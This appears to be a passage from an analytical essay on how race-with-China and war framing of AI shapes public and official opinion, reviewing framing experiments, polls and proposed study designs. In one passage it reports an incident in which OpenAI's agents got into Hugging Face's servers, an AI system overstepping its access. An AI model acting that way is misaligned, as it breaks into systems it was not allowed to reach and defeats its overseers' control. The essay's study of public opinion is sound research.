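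The articles mostly made little difference. The nationalist article did not significantly raise support for military investment. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with the investment statement. The Hawking article carried the same warning about war but had no such effect. The Musk result needs repeating because three articles and two statements make six comparisons, and if each had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be roughly one in four.

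The size of that result is also unclear. Zhang and Dafoe report that agreement fell "by 27%", without saying in that passage what the percentage refers to. If 27 in every 100 people stopped agreeing, the effect would be very large. But the figure could instead describe a relative fall in the average level of agreement with the investment statement, which was weak to begin with. If that average were 0.6 on a scale from −2 to 2, for example, a 27 per cent fall would be only 0.16 points. The figure should therefore not be quoted as 27 percentage points.

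The experiment also can't show what effect the words "arms race" have, because every participant read them, including those who got no article. It tested arguments about a race that participants had already been told was starting.

Its most useful finding may be that people didn't see the two policies as alternatives. Answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), and 29 per cent of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military investment. Many members of the public had not chosen between safety and competition, though politicians who talk about a race often present them as a choice.

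### Wording or content?

Critics such as Sinha, who objected to phrases like "rogue agency", believe humanlike language about AI misleads the public. A newer experiment separates the words from the message better than any other on AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) took published articles about language models and recommendation systems and edited each into two versions with the same content. In one version, nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

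Hou and colleagues recruited Americans online and questioned them before and after they read seven or eight pages. Participants ranked who was to blame when AI caused harm. They also judged whether people might lose control of AI, whether AI would replace workers, whether safety tests work, and whether AI is good for society. After the researchers removed people who had failed a reading test, 815 participants remained.

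The humanlike wording had little or no effect on any of these views. A separate group of 97 people read articles that warned explicitly of severe dangers from AI, and their views changed substantially. They also described AI in more humanlike terms afterwards. One of the articles suggested that AI could soon rival nuclear weapons in power, so the comparisons made earlier in this debate may well be persuasive when they come with an argument.

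This is good evidence that reading humanlike language once does little harm. It is weaker evidence about words like "rogue" or "breakout", because Hou and colleagues deliberately chose neutral articles and made mild changes. A word such as "breakout" can also add a factual claim that a neutral description lacks.

Warnings about catastrophe seem to change opinion, but not always in the way critics fear. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about current harms. Noema's argument that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from present problems implies otherwise, since people who read about extinction should then care less about bias or lost jobs. The review adds that the experiment leaves open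 whether such stories affect what governments fund or which experts they consult.

Facts about pollution can also change opinion. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found this in a study of 2,142 Americans, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. Some people read about AI's environmental benefits, such as saving energy in buildings, others read about its environmental harms, such as the electricity used for training, and a control group read neither. Everyone then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100.

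| | After reading about benefits | After reading about costs |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | Up 20.5 points | Down 29.4 points |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | Down 4.2 points (could be chance) | Up 5.4 points |
| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | Up 15.4 points | Down 6.3 points |

Reading about costs lowered people's beliefs about the environment by more than five times as much as it raised their support for regulation. The 5.4-point rise in support passes the usual statistical threshold only because Brodeur and colleagues predicted its direction in advance and tested for a change in that direction alone. Support for subsidies changed more, perhaps because the text on benefits was about the technology the subsidies would fund. It made almost no difference whether the information came from a scientist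 or a journalist.

Changing how people picture AI will probably have a much smaller effect on what policies they support. People can accept, for example, that AI uses a lot of electricity without changing their view of regulation.

### What campaigners have tested

Organisations that advise campaigns run their own message tests, usually to find out what works and less often why. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the American think tank FrameWorks Institute, recommends describing AI as an "echo" or an "amplifier" of society's biases. Its evidence includes survey experiments that the institute ran with 7,867 adults between July 2022 and March 2023, when most of the public had little or no experience of chatbots.

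"Echo" on its own raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.75 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance. When FrameWorks Institute added an explanation that AI echoes the interests of powerful people, the increase was 6.5 per cent. Most of that increase therefore seems to have come from the argument about power. People in the control group read nothing, so the experiment cannot show whether the same argument would have worked as well without the echo. The survey also asked about policies such as compulsory audits and the right to sue AI companies, but the results published in support of the recommendations cover only how people understand AI.

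In focus groups and interviews, people who had feared an AI takeover seemed reassured when told that AI finds patterns in data and isn't conscious. The FrameWorks Institute counts this as a success because it regards the fear as a misconception. But a system doesn't have to be conscious to break into a server. Whether a message calms or frightens people doesn't show how accurately it describes the danger.

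Market researchers tested warnings about AI again in summer 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. In July the script cited warnings about catastrophe from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the script instead described how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers, an incident few participants had heard about. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect and says many participants were horrified.

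A real incident may well persuade people who distrust technology executives. However, the researchers also changed other parts of the script. They replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, and admitted that the dangers sounded like science fiction. Engagious doesn't give the number of participants or name a client. The test also had no control group, so it can only suggest ideas for an experiment.

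Two of its observations bear on race language. People supported specific measures, such as incident reports and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Some conservative men feared that nothing would restrain China if America regulated itself, but this fear did not automatically make them want to race, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

### What polls find when they mention China

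Polls show how much answers depend on the question, though they can't show what caused an opinion. RAND, in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), and Pew Research Center, in *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), asked how important it was for the United States to lead in AI, without mentioning a trade-off. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a poll by Change Research that did mention one. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked about American leadership as one of several goals. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) introduces their results, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives more detail.

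| Poll | People asked | Question | Result | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2,000 adults, spring 2025 | How important is US leadership in AI, from 0 to 10? | 72% gave at least 6; 37% gave 10 | RAND, from its own income and donors' gifts |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults, June 2026 | How important is it that the US is the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very; 34% somewhat; 22% not too or not at all | Pew, a non-profit |
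| Swartz, for Change Research | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter AI rules, even if China might take the lead? | A majority chose stricter rules | No outside sponsor named |
| Labow, for AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, September 2026 | How important is each of several goals for government? | About 80% rated human control highly; slightly under half rated competing with China highly | AP and NORC |

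The first two polls are closer than they look. A score of 6 is barely above the middle of RAND's scale, so counting it as "crucial" is generous. If we count only scores of 9 and 10, the figure falls to 44.5 per cent, close to Pew's 43. RAND concludes that Americans seem to agree that winning the race should be a top national priority. But people can call something important without putting it above anything else, and RAND did not ask them to rank it. In the AP-NORC poll, where people could compare several goals, competition with China came behind human control, jobs, the environment, economic growth and innovation.

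When Change Research made people choose, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. It had found much the same in March 2025, when a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. Swartz concludes that voters want both safety and the lead but choose safety when they can't have both. This is evidence against the claim by some politicians that the public would never accept falling behind. Still, "potentially ceding the lead" is a vague description of what Americans could lose. More people might have chosen the lead if the question had warned, as Vance did, that Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

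A 2024 poll suggests that mentioning China shifts opinion, but not decisively. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group founded by the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, found that 66 per cent of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19 per cent preferred to allow it. Support for limits softened when the question raised the possibility of China becoming the leader, but rapid development remained a minority position. The group highlighted the softening in its advice on how to use the data.

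Years of talk about winning have not made most Americans want AI to develop faster. In the AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Even among Republicans, 54 per cent said too fast. The share who said so might have been higher if nobody had mentioned a race, but we can't tell.

The talk hasn't convinced many Americans that their country is ahead, either. Trump told the United Nations that the country was leading "by a lot", but in June only 12 per cent of Americans thought the United States was more advanced than China in AI. Three times as many thought China was ahead, and a third weren't sure. Pew Research Center also found that 54 per cent of Republicans, but only 34 per cent of Democrats, considered American leadership extremely or very important. Leading politicians in both parties talk about beating China, so voters may be responding to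 who is speaking, or to their existing views of China, as much as to the words.

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans worried more about other people using AI to do harm than about AI itself, so war between humans and machines is not most people's main worry. The poll also found that 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

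### Officials, time and rival messages

All these experiments tested members of the public, mostly paid online volunteers. The people who write AI policy know more about the subject, hear from lobbyists and have careers to protect. Trump used the race argument when he cancelled his executive order in May 2026, but executives had also been in touch with him, so we can't tell from this case what the words contributed.

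In a 2018 study, Sheffer and colleagues gave elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel several standard tests of decision-making. In one, which resembled Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem, the politicians' willingness to take risks depended strongly on the wording. This makes it plausible that war language affects officials too, though describing one outcome in two ways is different from calling a policy a war.

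Most experiments also measure support within minutes of reading, while a bill can take a year to pass. A small effect might fade by the next morning, or it might build up as people hear the same phrase every week for years, in which case experiments could miss it. CSET's counts of press articles show that talk of an AI race was well established before 2020, so many people in a control group will have absorbed it long before the experiment. Comparing them with people who read the phrase once more shows only the effect of one extra exposure.

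The AI experiments gave each person only one side of the argument, but in politics people also hear the other side. Political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2007 that competition between framings changes their influence but does not eliminate it, and that a strong argument matters more than a frequently repeated one. When they separated opposing messages by days or weeks in later experiments, most people gave more weight to the latest one. A warning about China just before a vote could therefore matter more than months of earlier speeches.

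### What a better test would measure

A better experiment would start with one real policy, such as Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days. Every participant would read the same facts about it. Researchers would describe the problem to one group as a race with China, to others as a war with China, pollution or an industrial disaster, and to the last group in plain language. Half of each group would also read a factual argument, such as that the rule would not bind Chinese companies. Researchers could see whether the metaphor or the argument had changed people's minds.

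To detect a seven-point difference between any two of five wordings, researchers would need about 800 people for each wording, or 4,000 in total. They should ask the same people again a month later, and if a quarter dropped out by then, they would need to start with about 5,300. Additional groups would read two rival descriptions, since that is closer to what voters experience.

The questions should make people choose between specific rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, first measured general agreement that AI needs regulation, which was highest in China, Britain and the United States. It then used a conjoint experiment, varying the features of possible regulations to see which ones people preferred. Researchers could use the same method to vary the length of a delay, the risk it prevents and the chance that China takes the lead. They could then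 calculate how many months of delay people would accept to halve a given risk, and whether war language shortens that time.

The same experiment could measure enmity, the key number in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race. Researchers would ask participants to choose between two outcomes. In one, China builds a powerful AI system first and it is certain to work safely. In the other, the United States builds it first, with some chance of disaster. Researchers would raise that chance until the participant preferred the Chinese system. In the model, a safe American win is worth 1, a disaster 0 and a safe Chinese win 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A person who accepts a risk of up to 30 per cent therefore values a safe Chinese win at 0.7, so *e* is 0.3. If people who read about a war accepted higher risks than people who read the plain version, the difference would show how much the words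 had raised enmity.

Officials are harder to study because there are few of them. With 200 congressional staff members split between two wordings, researchers could reliably detect a gap only if it were about 20 percentage points or larger, roughly the size of the gap between the beast and virus wordings. They could learn more from each person by asking for several decisions, such as which amendments to recommend and which witnesses to invite. The choice of witnesses would be especially revealing, because a staff member who reads about a war might call a general, while one who reads about an industrial disaster might call an accident investigator.
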